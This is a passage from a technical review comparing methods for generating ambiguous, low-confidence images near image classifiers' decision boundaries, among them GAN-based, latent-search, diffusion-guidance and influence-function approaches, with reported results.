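Here G(z) is the image generated from the code z, and C(G(z)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to one of the two classes. L_GAN is the usual generator loss, which is low when the discriminator classifies the image as real. The term |C(G(z)) − 0.5| is the confusion distance, which is 0 when both classes have equal probability and 0.5 when one class has probability 1, and α scales this term. The classifier's weights stay fixed, but training the generator requires the classifier's gradients.

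The two parts of the loss conflict. Most real digits are clear, so the discriminator tends to reject images halfway between two digits. De Jong (2024), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Model Performance*, reran the original settings on 8s and 0s. The images had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, where lower is better) of 12.71 and an average confusion distance of 0.42, which corresponds to an average top probability of 0.92, so the classifier was still confident about most of them. An automatic search over training settings lowered the FID to 10.12 and the confusion distance to 0.34. Another setting lowered the confusion distance to 0.29 but raised the FID to 29.73, and images with a distance of around 0.25 contained visible noise. A generator can easily lower a classifier's confidence by adding noise, but this reveals little about what separates an 8 from a 0.

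An average confusion distance can also be misleading. A value of 0.25 could mean that every image has a top probability of 0.75, or that half are exact ties and half are certain. Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, therefore kept only the images with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 before clustering them. They started with 15,000 images for each of 15 combinations of classifier and class pair. The filter removed 86% of the images on average, and the FID of the remaining ones was 250 points higher. FID tends to be higher for smaller samples, which may explain part of the increase, but an increase this large suggests that many of the near-ties were poor images.

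### What the second version changed

Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues (2024), in *GASTeNv2*, made two changes. The first was to restore convolutional layers that the original version had replaced with simpler linear ones, at the start of the generator and the end of the discriminator. The second was to replace the confusion distance with a Gaussian loss:

L = L_GAN + α · [½ log σ² + (C(G(z)) − 0.5)² / 2σ²]

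The logarithm has no effect on training because σ² is fixed. The remaining term is a squared penalty of the kind that Booth and colleagues use to widen a level set. With α = 1 and σ² = 0.005, its slope is 98 for an image that the classifier scores at 0.99 and 10 for one at 0.55. The original loss with α = 25 has a slope of 25 for both. The Gaussian loss is therefore steeper for confident images than for uncertain ones, which is useful because the classifier's output barely responds to small changes in confident images.

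The table covers three classifiers of different sizes, each with 10,000 generated images of 5s and 3s. For each version, the researchers used the training settings that gave the lowest average confusion distance.

| Version | Images with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 | FID of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16–26% | 5.8–11.8 |
| Restored layers, original loss | 46–68% | 20.5–24.7 |
| Restored layers, Gaussian loss | 51–66% | 26.6–32.8 |

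Most of the gain in near-ties came from the restored layers. The Gaussian loss raised the share of near-ties by five to seven percentage points for the two larger classifiers, lowered it by one for the smallest, and made the FID worse for all three. It also didn't produce the intended spread of probabilities. If the classifier's outputs had followed a Gaussian distribution with σ² = 0.005, about 84% of them would have been between 0.4 and 0.6. The restored layers also made training more stable. Two of the original version's runs on 7s and 1s ended in mode collapse, and none of the new version's did.

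Generating extra images and discarding most of them takes little time, so a higher share of near-ties may not be worth the loss of realism. Teixeira and colleagues had enough near-ties from the original version to calculate their FID only for the smallest classifier, where it was 9.2, compared with 20.1 for near-ties from the version with restored layers and the original loss. At least in that case, filtering the original generator's output gave more realistic boundary images. However, FID is an imperfect guide here because it measures the difference from ordinary 5s and 3s, and even perfectly drawn ambiguous digits would differ from those.

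### Ambiguous to one classifier, or to any?

The images GASTeN generates are near-ties for the classifier used in its loss, but another classifier or a person may find them clear. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) examined the 300 MNIST test images with the highest entropy under an ordinary classifier and judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. Some of the other 282 were not valid digits, and others were clear digits that the classifier should have recognized.

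They call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a true probability above zero. This definition is very broad if taken literally, since every input in the two-Gaussian example would qualify, but it is useful because it treats ambiguity as a property of the task, whereas a decision boundary depends on the classifier. If a band of ambiguous inputs separates two classes, a good classifier's boundary runs through that band. Where the boundary leaves the band, the classifier gets some unambiguous inputs wrong. Unambiguous images at the boundary are therefore evidence of a fault, and adding images from the misclassified area to the training data should help, though adding truly ambiguous ones may not.

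Their generator, AmbiGuess, samples from the latent space of an adversarial autoencoder and does not use the probed classifier. An adversarial autoencoder is an encoder and decoder trained with a discriminator that keeps the codes close to a chosen distribution. Each autoencoder learns just two classes, and gradients guide the sampling toward codes between them. Every generated image comes with a probability for each class instead of a single label. Weiss and colleagues used the images to test 16 ways of detecting inputs that a classifier is likely to get wrong. Plain softmax confidence did well on the ambiguous images, which suggests that such images usually lie near a classifier's boundary, even though many boundary images are not ambiguous. The best detectors of ambiguity were worse at detecting invalid or unfamiliar inputs, and vice versa.

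In *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*, Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues try to get the same independence by modifying GASTeN. They replace the single classifier in its loss with the average of 50 classifiers that differ in architecture and train on separate parts of the data. When the task was to tell 9s from 8s, the 50 classifiers' average prediction on the generated digits was close to a tie, with a confusion distance of 0.08. But ConvNext, a large pretrained image classifier adapted to the same task, had an average confusion distance of 0.48 on these digits, which corresponds to an average top probability of 0.98. For ViT, another pretrained classifier, the distance was 0.39.

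Teixeira and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, and it may be. However, an average of 0.5 can also arise when 25 classifiers assign nearly all their probability to 9 and 25 assign it to 8, so the loss does not guarantee that the image is a near-tie for any one of them. The researchers inspected the images but did not collect human labels, which they suggest as a further check. An image that is a near-tie for one classifier may not be for another, so probing requires running the probed classifier on every borrowed image.

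### Approaching the boundary from both sides

DeepDIG, a method by Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, finds almost exact ties between two chosen classes, s and t:

1. Train an autoencoder to alter real images of class s as little as possible while making the classifier predict t.
2. Train a second autoencoder to alter those images, again as little as possible, so that the classifier predicts s once more.
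3. For each pair of images from steps 1 and 2, take the midpoint, keep the half of the line on which the prediction changes, and repeat until the two probabilities differ by less than a small threshold, such as 0.0001.

The first two steps need the classifier's gradients, but the last needs only its predictions. Twenty rounds of halving shorten the line by a factor of about a million. The search fails if a midpoint falls into a third class. Karimi and colleagues run the method both from s to t and from t to s, because starting from only one class would give a one-sided picture of the boundary.

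DeepDIG is precise, but a person may learn little from its images. Its first step rewards the smallest change that fools the classifier, and such changes can be nearly invisible. Gomes and colleagues note that many boundary images are noisy, with patterns that people cannot see. An image that looks like an ordinary 5 but lies on the boundary with 3 shows that the classifier is fragile there, but not which visible feature the classifier uses to distinguish 5s from 3s.

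### Searching a latent space with a genetic algorithm

SINVAD, which Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) describe in *SINVAD*, keeps the search among plausible images by working in a VAE's latent space. It uses a genetic algorithm, which maintains a population of candidates, combines and alters them at random, and keeps the best. The search starts by encoding a real image and adding random noise to its code to make the first population. Each candidate then gets a score:

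- infinity, if the classifier still predicts the original class
- otherwise, the distance between the candidate's code and the original's

SINVAD keeps the candidates with the lowest scores. The closest image with a different predicted class should lie just across the boundary, even though the score does not include a probability of 0.5. The starting noise has to be large because a candidate gets no useful score until its predicted class changes. The classifier only has to return a predicted class, so SINVAD works even when the probabilities are hidden.

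Kang and colleagues first compared searches over pixels and over latent codes, using a different target score. Both searches reached the target, but the pixel search returned something like static and the latent search returned a recognizable digit. To test whether the boundary images were near the boundary, they switched off random neurons in the classifier and measured how much its probabilities varied. On MNIST, the variation was 0.75 for generated images and 0.14 for test images. This is indirect evidence, since unfamiliar images could also make the predictions unstable. Reporting the classifier's probabilities would have been a simpler test.

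The search can also target a particular class, and its success rate is informative. In 1,000 attempts for each pair of digits, the search succeeded more often for pairs that look alike. When the researchers deliberately mixed up some 0 and 1 labels in the training data, the success rate between those digits started to rise at a lower level of mixing than the test error rate did. A failed search is harder to interpret, because the VAE may be unable to generate the images needed.

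### Mixing the codes of two images

Mimicry, from Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, starts from two generated images and mixes their features. It uses StyleGAN, a type of GAN whose intermediate code has a separate part for each layer of the generator. The early parts mostly control shape and perspective, the middle ones texture and finer structure, and the last ones color. The procedure is as follows:

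1. Generate an image of the chosen class, and check that the classifier recognizes it.
2. Find the second most probable class, and generate an image of that class.
3. Blend the two codes layer by layer, with a separate weight for each layer.
4. Let an evolutionary optimizer adjust the weights to balance the two class probabilities, while also favoring weights unlike those already tried.

The balance score is |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities, and it should be as close to zero as possible. For a fixed pair of classes, it would also be zero at (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), where a third class has nearly all the probability. Booth and colleagues rule out this case with a second condition. Mimicry makes it less likely by letting the target class change during the search. The original class dropped out of the top two in at most 1% of Mimicry's final images on four datasets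 and 7% on the fifth, compared with up to 59% for SINVAD.

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD and DeepJanus on five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-10 and ten animal classes from ImageNet. DeepJanus edits the outlines of shapes, so it works only on the first three. Each method could query the classifier up to 15,000 times per image. They measured how far the classifier's probabilities were from an exact two-way tie. Mimicry's images were closer to a tie than the other methods' on every dataset, although on MNIST the difference from SINVAD could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). The measure favors Mimicry somewhat, because it resembles the score Mimicry optimizes, whereas the 2020 version of SINVAD minimizes the distance from the original image.

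About 20 people per dataset then looked at ten images from each method and selected every class they could recognize. An image counted as valid if a person recognized any class in it. The last three columns give the share of ratings that named the original class or the target class.

| Dataset | Valid: Mimicry | Valid: SINVAD | Valid: DeepJanus | Original or target: Mimicry | Original or target: SINVAD | Original or target: DeepJanus |
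|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 63% | 78% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94% | 76% | 82% | 70% | 48% | 47% |
| House numbers | 87% | 67% | 79% | 57% | 37% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 59% | – | 56% | 38% | – |
| ImageNet | 71% | 71% | – | 25% | 31% | – |

Mimicry had clearly higher validity on the first four datasets, but validity is a lenient standard. On ImageNet, people recognized some animal in 71% of cases but one of the two relevant animals in only 25%. When a classifier splits its probability between a hen and an ostrich and people see neither, the image reveals little about the border between the two classes. SINVAD did slightly better on ImageNet because it mostly blurs existing photographs, so the original animal often remains visible. With only ten images per method, one or two odd ones can also shift these figures considerably.

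The ratings also don't show how many images looked ambiguous. On MNIST, 46% of ratings for Mimicry named the original digit and 42% named the target. Most images could have resembled both digits, or about half could have clearly shown one digit and half the other. For DeepJanus, 69% of ratings named the original and 9% the target, so most of its digits still looked like the original. Weiss and colleagues' argument implies that those clear digits may be better evidence of faults in the classifier.

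Mimicry found near-ties for MNIST with a GAN whose ordinary digits had an FID of 0.91. This weakens, but does not refute, an earlier conclusion by Booth and colleagues. They rarely found ties with a GAN and concluded that classifiers seldom have low confidence on sharp, realistic images. Such ties could still be very rare among a GAN's ordinary samples, because blending the codes of two images layer by layer, as Mimicry does, can produce codes that the GAN would almost never use by itself.

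### Paths that cross the boundary

A path starts from one particular image and changes it until the classifier's prediction changes. *xGEMs* (2018) does this by looking for the latent code z that minimizes

L(x*, G(z)) + λ · ℓ(f(G(z)), y_target)

where x* is the starting image and G the generator. The first term keeps the new image similar to the old one, and the second is the classifier's loss for the target class. The search moves through the latent space until the predicted label switches, and the image at the switch point is the result. It is a counterfactual, restricted to images that the generator can make.

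Progressive exaggeration, which Singla, Pollack and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a generator to modify an image so that the classifier's probability changes by a requested amount. Requesting larger and larger changes gives a series of images that runs from one side of the decision boundary to the other. Other terms in the loss keep the images realistic and preserve whatever does not need to change.

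A path explains the prediction for one input, while a sample of boundary cases describes the border between two classes. On a path from a 7 to a 1, the slant and thickness of the stroke should stay about the same, so a shrinking top bar stands out. In a sample of unrelated boundary cases, everything varies at once and the viewer has to find the common factor. But a path crosses the boundary at only one place, and another 7 might become a 1 in a different way. Running paths from many images helps, but the crossing points depend on the starting images and on which part of the boundary is nearest to them, so their frequencies do not show how common each kind of boundary case is.

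### Choosing a method

| Method | Access to the classifier | Main cost | Source of variety | Main threat to realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASTeN | Gradients | Training a GAN for each classifier and pair | Random codes | Noise, mode collapse |
| DeepDIG | Gradients | Training two autoencoders for each direction | Real starting images | Nearly invisible changes |
| SINVAD | Predicted class | A search for each image | Real starting images and random noise | Blur |
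| Mimicry | Probabilities | Up to 15,000 queries for each image | Random pairs of generated images | Objects that belong to neither class |
| xGEMs | Gradients | An optimization for each image | The chosen starting images | Limits of the generator |
| Progressive exaggeration | Gradients | Training a generator for each classifier | The chosen starting images | Limits of the generator |

For a classifier that one can only query, the options are SINVAD, Mimicry, and a random-walk version of the Markov chain. In tests by Weißl and colleagues, SINVAD ran 15,000 steps in 3 to 8 seconds, while Mimicry took about 80 seconds on small images and nearly seven minutes on ImageNet. SINVAD is reasonable for digits because it is faster and its images were about as close to a tie as Mimicry's. On color photographs, its results were poor enough that Mimicry's extra time seems worthwhile.

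If gradients are available, GASTeN is an efficient way to generate many images of the same pair of digits. MNIST has about 11,600 training images of 5s and 3s. Training for 40 passes through the data, with one generated image for each real one, would send roughly 460,000 generated images through the classifier, about as many as Mimicry's limit allows for 31 images. After training, each new image takes one pass through the generator and one through the classifier to check the classifier's confidence. Searching makes more sense than training 45 GANs for a first look at a few images of each of the 45 pairs of digits.

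Methods that use gradients are harder to apply to text classifiers, because a generator cannot adjust a word by tiny amounts as it can a pixel. Kang and colleagues suggest extending their search to other kinds of data, since it does not depend on how the classifier works inside. For text, a language model could replace the VAE and propose rewrites of a sentence, and the search would keep those that bring the two class probabilities closer together. The rewrites would probably be fluent, but people would still have to check whether a rewritten review is between positive and negative or merely contains a phrase that confuses the classifier.

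## How do diffusion models produce high-entropy examples?

A diffusion model builds an image over many steps, so the probed classifier can influence the image as it forms. The most direct method adds the gradient of the classifier's entropy to every step. When one can only query the classifier, other options are to average the diffusion model's predictions for two classes or to train a new model on inputs that already have high entropy.

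### Adding entropy to the score

The score, ∇ log p(x), is the gradient of the log density with respect to the image, and it points toward more plausible images. A diffusion model learns the score at every noise level, because the noise it predicts is the score multiplied by −σ_t, where σ_t is the amount of noise at step t.

Suppose the goal is to sample images in proportion to

p(x) · exp(ω H(f(x)))

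where f(x) stands for the probed classifier's probabilities and ω sets how much high entropy counts. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient removes the unknown constant:

∇ log p(x) + ω ∇H(f(x))

The diffusion model supplies the first term and the probed classifier the second. This holds for clean images, but sampling has to pass through noisy ones. For a noisy image x_t, the exact second term is

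∇ log E[exp(ω H(f(x₀))) | x_t]

where the average runs over every clean image x₀ that could have become x_t. Estimating it would mean finishing the image many times at every step. The usual shortcut is to average the clean images first and calculate a single entropy. One noise prediction, ε(x_t), is enough to find that average image:

x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t ε(x_t)) / √α_t

Here √α_t is the weight of the clean image in x_t. The guided score is then

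∇ log p(x_t) + ω ∇H(f(x̂₀))

The gradient is with respect to x_t, so it must be backpropagated through both the classifier and the diffusion model. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki et al., 2025) uses this form with a text-to-image model. It also prompts the model with a class name, which replaces p(x_t) with p(x_t|y).

### Why not give the classifier the noisy image?

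An ordinary classifier learns from clean images, so its probabilities for a noisy, half-finished image are unreliable. Classifier guidance, the older remedy, trains a separate classifier on noisy images. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) uses such a classifier to guide an image toward two classes at once, computing one gradient on the noisy image and the other on the predicted clean image. A separate classifier is unsuitable for probing because the entropy would be that of the new classifier, not the one being probed. The probed classifier can be applied to the predicted clean image without retraining.

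However, the shortcut can be badly wrong at high noise levels. In the two-Gaussian example with m = 3, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2.83 and the noisy input is exactly 0. The average clean input is also 0, where the entropy is at its maximum of 0.69 nats. But most of the clean inputs that could have produced this noisy input lie well inside one class or the other, and fewer than 1% have a top probability below 0.9.

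Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, cite a proof that the shortcut does not approximate the exact term. They argue that it can still work because each step moves the predicted image in a direction that improves the chosen objective. They can guarantee this improvement only once the noise is low, and only under some smoothness assumptions. When they guided a diffusion model toward a bird class with an off-the-shelf classifier, the classifier's loss fluctuated at first and then fell quickly.

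Researchers disagree about how useful the early predictions are. *ExpertGen* (2025), which generates faces, describes guidance from them as unreliable at most steps. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues found that they were blurry but already showed color and rough shape, and considered this sufficient. Both could be right, since a blurry image may show that a bus is the wrong color but not whether a 7 has a short bar. Handke and colleagues found that most classes are settled at intermediate noise levels, so waiting for a sharp prediction is only a partial solution.

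### What happens as the weight grows?

With ω = 0, the model generates ordinary images. In the two-Gaussian example with m = 3, the density pulls an input at x = 0.5 toward the center of class B with strength 2.2, and the entropy pulls it toward the class boundary with strength 0.81ω. The input moves toward the boundary if ω is above about 2.7. At x = 2, the density's pull is 1.0 and the entropy's is only 0.0004ω, so ω would have to exceed 2,000. A weight large enough to turn a confident input around would therefore overwhelm the density's pull near the boundary, where that pull is needed to keep images realistic. It is better to apply moderate guidance before the image becomes clear.

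Askari-Hemmat and colleagues measured the effect of ω on training. They trained classifiers on synthetic images of 100 ImageNet classes, with the same final number of images each time, and tested them on real photographs:

| ω | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61.6% |
| 0.03 | 66.7% |
| 0.05 | 68.0% |
| 0.07 | 66.9% |

These weights can't be compared with those in the two-Gaussian example because the gradients have a different scale. The drop at 0.07 is small, but in a separate experiment accuracy also rose and then fell as guidance became stronger. The researchers suspect that strong guidance produces harmful outliers.

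### Three objectives for guidance

Entropy is only one possible objective. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated digits with a small diffusion model and five digit classifiers, using objectives that amount to minimizing the following quantities:

- maximum entropy: −H(f(x))
- two equal classes, i and j: −½ log f(x)ᵢ − ½ log f(x)ⱼ
- disagreement between two classifiers: −log f₁(x)ᵢ − log f₂(x)ⱼ

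The second is the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities and a target of half i and half j. An exact tie between i and j scores 0.69, a split of 0.9 and 0.1 between them scores 1.20, and an even split among ten digits scores 2.30. Under maximum entropy, the ten-way split ranks highest.

The two-class target also has the practical advantage of a larger gradient than entropy when the classifier is confident. At x = 2 in the two-Gaussian example, its gradient toward the tie is 3.0, compared with 0.0004 for entropy. This is because the logarithm of the smaller probability keeps changing at a steady rate as that probability approaches zero, while the entropy flattens out.

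The disagreement objective guides generation toward images that one classifier assigns to class i and the other to class j, both with high confidence. A version without chosen classes maximizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two classifiers' probabilities. The resulting images need not be low-confidence examples for either classifier, since two classifiers with different boundaries can both be confident about an input that lies between those boundaries. Wei and colleagues kept a disagreement image only if each classifier gave its intended digit a probability above 0.9. For the two-class target, they required both digits to have a probability above 0.4. Disagreement images can show where two classifiers differ, such as a model before and after an update, but they don't locate the boundary of a single classifier.

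In the paper's two-dimensional map of 900 images made with chosen classes and 900 made without, the images with chosen classes were more evenly spread. This is only a visual comparison of pixels, but the result makes sense because, without chosen classes, the sampler can keep producing the easiest kind of ambiguous digit. In tests with people, disagreement images split viewers between the two intended digits more often than images made with two-class targets did.

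Many more images passed the filters for the digit pairs 4 and 9 or 8 and 9 than for 1 and 3 or 1 and 5. The diffusion model was essential to image quality. Without it, the same kind of search produced severe noise, and a VAE produced blurry digits that varied little.

### Deliberate Practice: generating what the learner finds hard

Deliberate Practice, the method of Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, uses entropy guidance to train a classifier from scratch on synthetic images alone:

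1. Generate an initial set of images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using class names as prompts.
2. Train the classifier until its accuracy on a set of real photographs stops improving.
3. Generate more images, guided toward high entropy under the current classifier, and add them to the training set.
4. Return to step 2, and lower the learning rate in the last part of training.

The real photographs are used only to decide when to generate more images and to measure the result. The table compares the method with generating all the images in advance, for the same number of training steps.

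| Task | Method | Synthetic images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes | All in advance | 4 million | 62.3% |
| 100 classes | Deliberate Practice | 128,000 | 62.7% |
| 1,000 classes | All in advance | 13 million | 45.6% |
| 1,000 classes | Deliberate Practice | 640,000 | 47.9% |

The reported data saving is 7.5-fold for 100 classes and 20-fold for 1,000, although the figures above imply about 30-fold for 100 classes. With longer training on 1,000 classes, 6.5 million images gave 54.1% accuracy, about the same as an earlier method achieved with 64 million.

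Most of the benefit seems to come from the entropy guidance, because adding images in stages without it gave almost the same accuracy as generating them all in advance. Guidance makes each image take 1.82 times as long to generate, but the researchers estimate that it reached a similar accuracy with about a fifth of the computation needed to generate a huge pool and keep the most uncertain images.

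Real photographs remain much better training data for recognizing photographs. A classifier trained on 1.3 million of them reached 82.6% accuracy on the 1,000 classes, while the best Deliberate Practice result was 55.1%. On sketches of the same classes, however, Deliberate Practice did better, scoring 36.0% compared with 32.5% for the classifier trained on photographs.

### Does a training gain make an example a good explanation?

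The gain in accuracy is good evidence that the guided images, as a group, contained something the classifier had not yet learned, but weak evidence that any single image did. Training averages over hundreds of thousands of images, so a few thousand meaningless ones may do little harm. Meaningless images would matter more to a person, who may look at only thirty.

The classifier also receives a label for every image, which comes from the prompt. An image of an oddly colored school bus can teach it that school buses come in other colors, even if the image is far from the boundary with another class. A person looking at the same image learns that the classifier was unsure about it, but has to work out whether the color, the angle or a flaw in the image caused the uncertainty.

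Askari-Hemmat and colleagues give one example that comes close to an explanation. Early in training, guided images of school buses often had unusual colors or were nearly gray. Later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints. This suggests that the classifier had trouble with color first and shape later. That would be useful to know if it were confirmed by testing images with only the color changed.

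The same experiments show why such examples go out of date. Images that the classifier got wrong when they entered the training set had a lower error rate earlier in training, before the classifier had learned from them. Images can therefore become harder or easier as the decision boundary moves. The examples that Deliberate Practice generates during training reflect earlier versions of the classifier, so probing the finished one requires new examples.

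### Mixing two classes without the classifier's gradient

Rahimi and Marcel (2026), in *ScoreMix*, generate images between two classes with only a class-conditional diffusion model. At each step, they average its scores for the two classes:

S_mix = ½ S_A + ½ S_B

In the two-Gaussian example, this gives exactly a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 0, the point where the two classes tie. With m = 3, about 29% of its samples have a top probability below 0.9, compared with 0.4% of ordinary samples. The result is less predictable with real images, because averaging the scores at every noise level does not generally sample from a simple combination of the two densities. Rahimi and Marcel found that the weights should sum to one. Larger totals can make images less realistic, and smaller totals can leave noise in them.

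The method needs no gradients from the classifier, so it works with one that can only be queried. But it samples near the boundary between the generator's classes, which may differ from the classifier's boundary. If the classifier has wrongly put its boundary at x = 1, the samples still center on the generator's boundary at 0, where the classifier is 99.8% certain. Running the classifier on the finished images shows which ones it scores as near-ties, and a pair of classes with very few near-ties may deserve a closer look.

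Rahimi and Marcel tested ScoreMix mainly on face recognition, where each class is one person. They report that the mixed faces lie near the recognition model's boundary between the two source faces. At a very strict false-match limit, adding 200,000 mixed faces to 160,000 real ones raised the share of matching pairs recognized from 70.4% to 76.5% on one benchmark. On ImageNet, with mixed images labeled as partly one class and partly the other, accuracy rose by about one percentage point for two networks.

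Again, the most useful pairs for training are usually not the most useful for explaining mistakes. Averaged over six face recognition measures, accuracy was 63.8% without mixing, 64.9% when Rahimi and Marcel mixed similar faces and 67.4% when they mixed very different ones. But someone studying mistakes would usually start with similar faces, because the model is more likely to confuse them. The researchers also labeled each mixture as a new person, so the gain did not come from teaching the model how to separate the two original people.

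### Training a model on the uncertain inputs

Instead of steering an existing diffusion model, Crabtree and colleagues train a new one on the inputs with the highest entropy. They study separatrices, the boundaries between starting points that lead a physical or mathematical system to different outcomes. Their two-dimensional examples work as follows:

1. Run the system from 40,000 evenly spaced starting points, and label each point with its outcome.
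2. Train a neural network to predict the outcome from the starting point.
3. Calculate the entropy at 160,000 points, averaging the network's probabilities over several runs with random neurons switched off.
4. Train a score-based model, a close relative of a diffusion model, on the 16,000 points with the highest entropy.
5. Use it to generate new points.

Step 3 requires access to the network's neurons, but the ordinary posterior entropy could replace it for a classifier that one can only query. The cutoff controls the width of the band around the boundary. For a chemical reactor, small changes in the cutoff affected the retained points least when it kept only the top 3%, although this leaves fewer points to train on.

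A separatrix has a true location, unlike the border between two animals in photographs, so the samples can be checked against it. Crabtree and colleagues did this for the Lorenz system, a simplified model of air circulation, with settings that give it two stable end states. They used specialized software to compute the separatrix, a curved surface in three dimensions, from the equations.

| Comparison with the true boundary | High-entropy points from the classifier | Points from the generative model |
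|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the nearest point (Chamfer distance) | 3.05 | 1.58 |
| Share of the true boundary with a point nearby | 96.7% | 99% |
| Largest gap (Hausdorff distance) | 20.9 | 20.6 |

On average, the generated points were about half as far from the true boundary as the classifier's high-entropy points, which the model was trained on. The reason isn't clear, but the model's samples may concentrate in the middle of the high-entropy band. The largest gap between the points and the boundary hardly changed, though, and is about as large as the distance between the system's two end states (20.1). The samples are therefore good evidence of the boundary's overall shape but may be far off in places.

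Samples used to probe a classifier should match the classifier's own boundary, including its mistakes, rather than the true boundary. The Lorenz comparison uses the true boundary, so it combines the classifier's errors with the generative model's. The other two examples are closer to the right test because they compare the generated points with the high-entropy points. The average gap was about 0.01 in both, and the reactor plots are between one and ten units wide, so the model reproduced the high-entropy regions closely.

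Sparse training data can also raise the entropy, so the generative model may learn to produce points from false boundaries as well as real ones. In a dynamical system, one can check whether a boundary is real by running the system from a generated point and several of its neighbors to see whether the outcomes differ. For images, the closest equivalent is to ask people to label them.

The first steps are also harder with images, because neither an even grid over pixels nor the top tenth of a test set would supply enough realistic near-ties. The training images would have to come from a very large pool or from a search, such as Booth and colleagues' Markov chain. The new model could then supply more examples quickly, but it would also miss any kinds of examples that the search missed.

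### When the gradient fools the classifier

Guidance can raise the entropy without making the image look ambiguous. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that following a classifier's gradients can amount to an adversarial attack, a search for tiny changes that alter the prediction. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, some failed images had a low classifier loss but did not show the intended bird. So a low loss or high entropy does not prove that guidance worked as intended.

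Classifiers trained on noisy images are less prone to this problem, because noise smooths out their response to tiny changes. Shen and colleagues compared a noise-trained classifier with an ordinary one by starting from random backgrounds and taking 1,000 steps along each classifier's gradient, without a diffusion model. The noise-trained classifier's gradients produced something that resembled the target bird, while the ordinary classifier's did not.

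One remedy for ordinary classifiers is to make several altered copies of the predicted clean image and average the gradients, so that a tiny pattern affecting only one copy has little effect on the average. This suits probing well because it leaves the classifier unchanged, but it makes the search less likely to find real weaknesses to tiny changes. A simple check on the finished image is to shift or blur it slightly and run the classifier again. If the classifier becomes confident, its uncertainty probably depended on fine detail that a person would not notice.

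Wei and colleagues also guard against images that are not digits. They trained a network on people's judgments of whether an image is a digit, used it as a second source of guidance, and discarded images it scored below 0.5. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with people's judgments, so the filter is useful but will accept some poor images and reject some odd but valid digits.

### Keeping the examples varied

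Strong guidance can also make the images too similar to one another. Wei and colleagues tried adding a penalty for moving away from a randomly chosen real digit, so that different samples would start from different handwriting, but the result is closer to an edited digit than to a sample of boundary cases.

Entropy can itself serve to preserve variety. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, start from ordinary guidance toward a class y and add an entropy bonus:

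log p(y|x) + λ H(f(x))

The aim is to stop the classifier from becoming certain too early, because its gradient then nearly vanishes and guidance stops working. With two classes and ordinary softmax probabilities, the objective peaks when the chosen class has a probability of 0.9 if λ is about 0.5, and 0.6 if λ is about 4. The peak is never at an exact tie, so the objective produces less typical members of a class rather than true boundary cases.

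The benefit on ImageNet was small. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generator covers, rose from 0.67 to 0.69, while precision, the share of generated images that look like real ones, fell from 0.78 to 0.77. Javid and colleagues note that the bonus rewards uncertainty among all classes, including those unrelated to the chosen one. The entropy gradient also shrinks when the classifier is nearly certain, so the bonus can delay the problem but can do little once it has occurred.

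Replacing the entropy bonus with a fixed target distribution improved the Fréchet Inception Distance from 5.34 to 5.12, while the bonus had improved it only to 5.30. The target gave 10% of the probability to the chosen class and spread the other 90% evenly over all the classes. Its gradient has the same form as that of Wei and colleagues' two-class target and also remains strong when the classifier is confident.

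The choice of diffusion model also affects how varied the images are. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared four versions of Stable Diffusion by training a classifier on unguided images from each. The classifier reached 59.2% accuracy with images from version 1.5, but only 55.9% and 52.8% with images from the newer 2.1 and XL versions. They suspect that the newer models' images are less varied. If so, a model that makes more attractive pictures could also generate fewer of the unusual inputs that a classifier is unsure about.

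## Are low-confidence examples also influential?

Some low-confidence examples are influential, but low confidence alone does not make them so. Influence is how much a model's parameters or predictions would change if someone added, removed or reweighted an example. It depends on the example's label and the rest of the training data, whereas posterior entropy depends only on the probabilities the classifier returns.

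### The influence formula

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to retrain the model without it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over n examples. If one example z then gets a small extra weight ε, the parameters shift at the rate

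dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the parameters, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The gradient gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the parameters, and H gives the resistance from the training data as a whole. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. To get the influence on a prediction, one multiplies by the gradient of the loss on a test example:

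I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive value means that extra weight on z would raise the test loss. Koh and Liang checked the formula on a digit that a logistic regression model had misclassified. For each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that digit, they retrained the model without that image, and the changes in loss closely matched the estimates.

A generated example was never in the training set, so its influence is the effect of adding it, with ε = 1/n. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calls this "add-one-in" influence. The loss also requires a label, so someone has to decide whether an image between a 1 and a 7 counts as a 1 or a 7. Switching the label reverses the direction in which the image shifts the parameters.

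### What logistic regression shows

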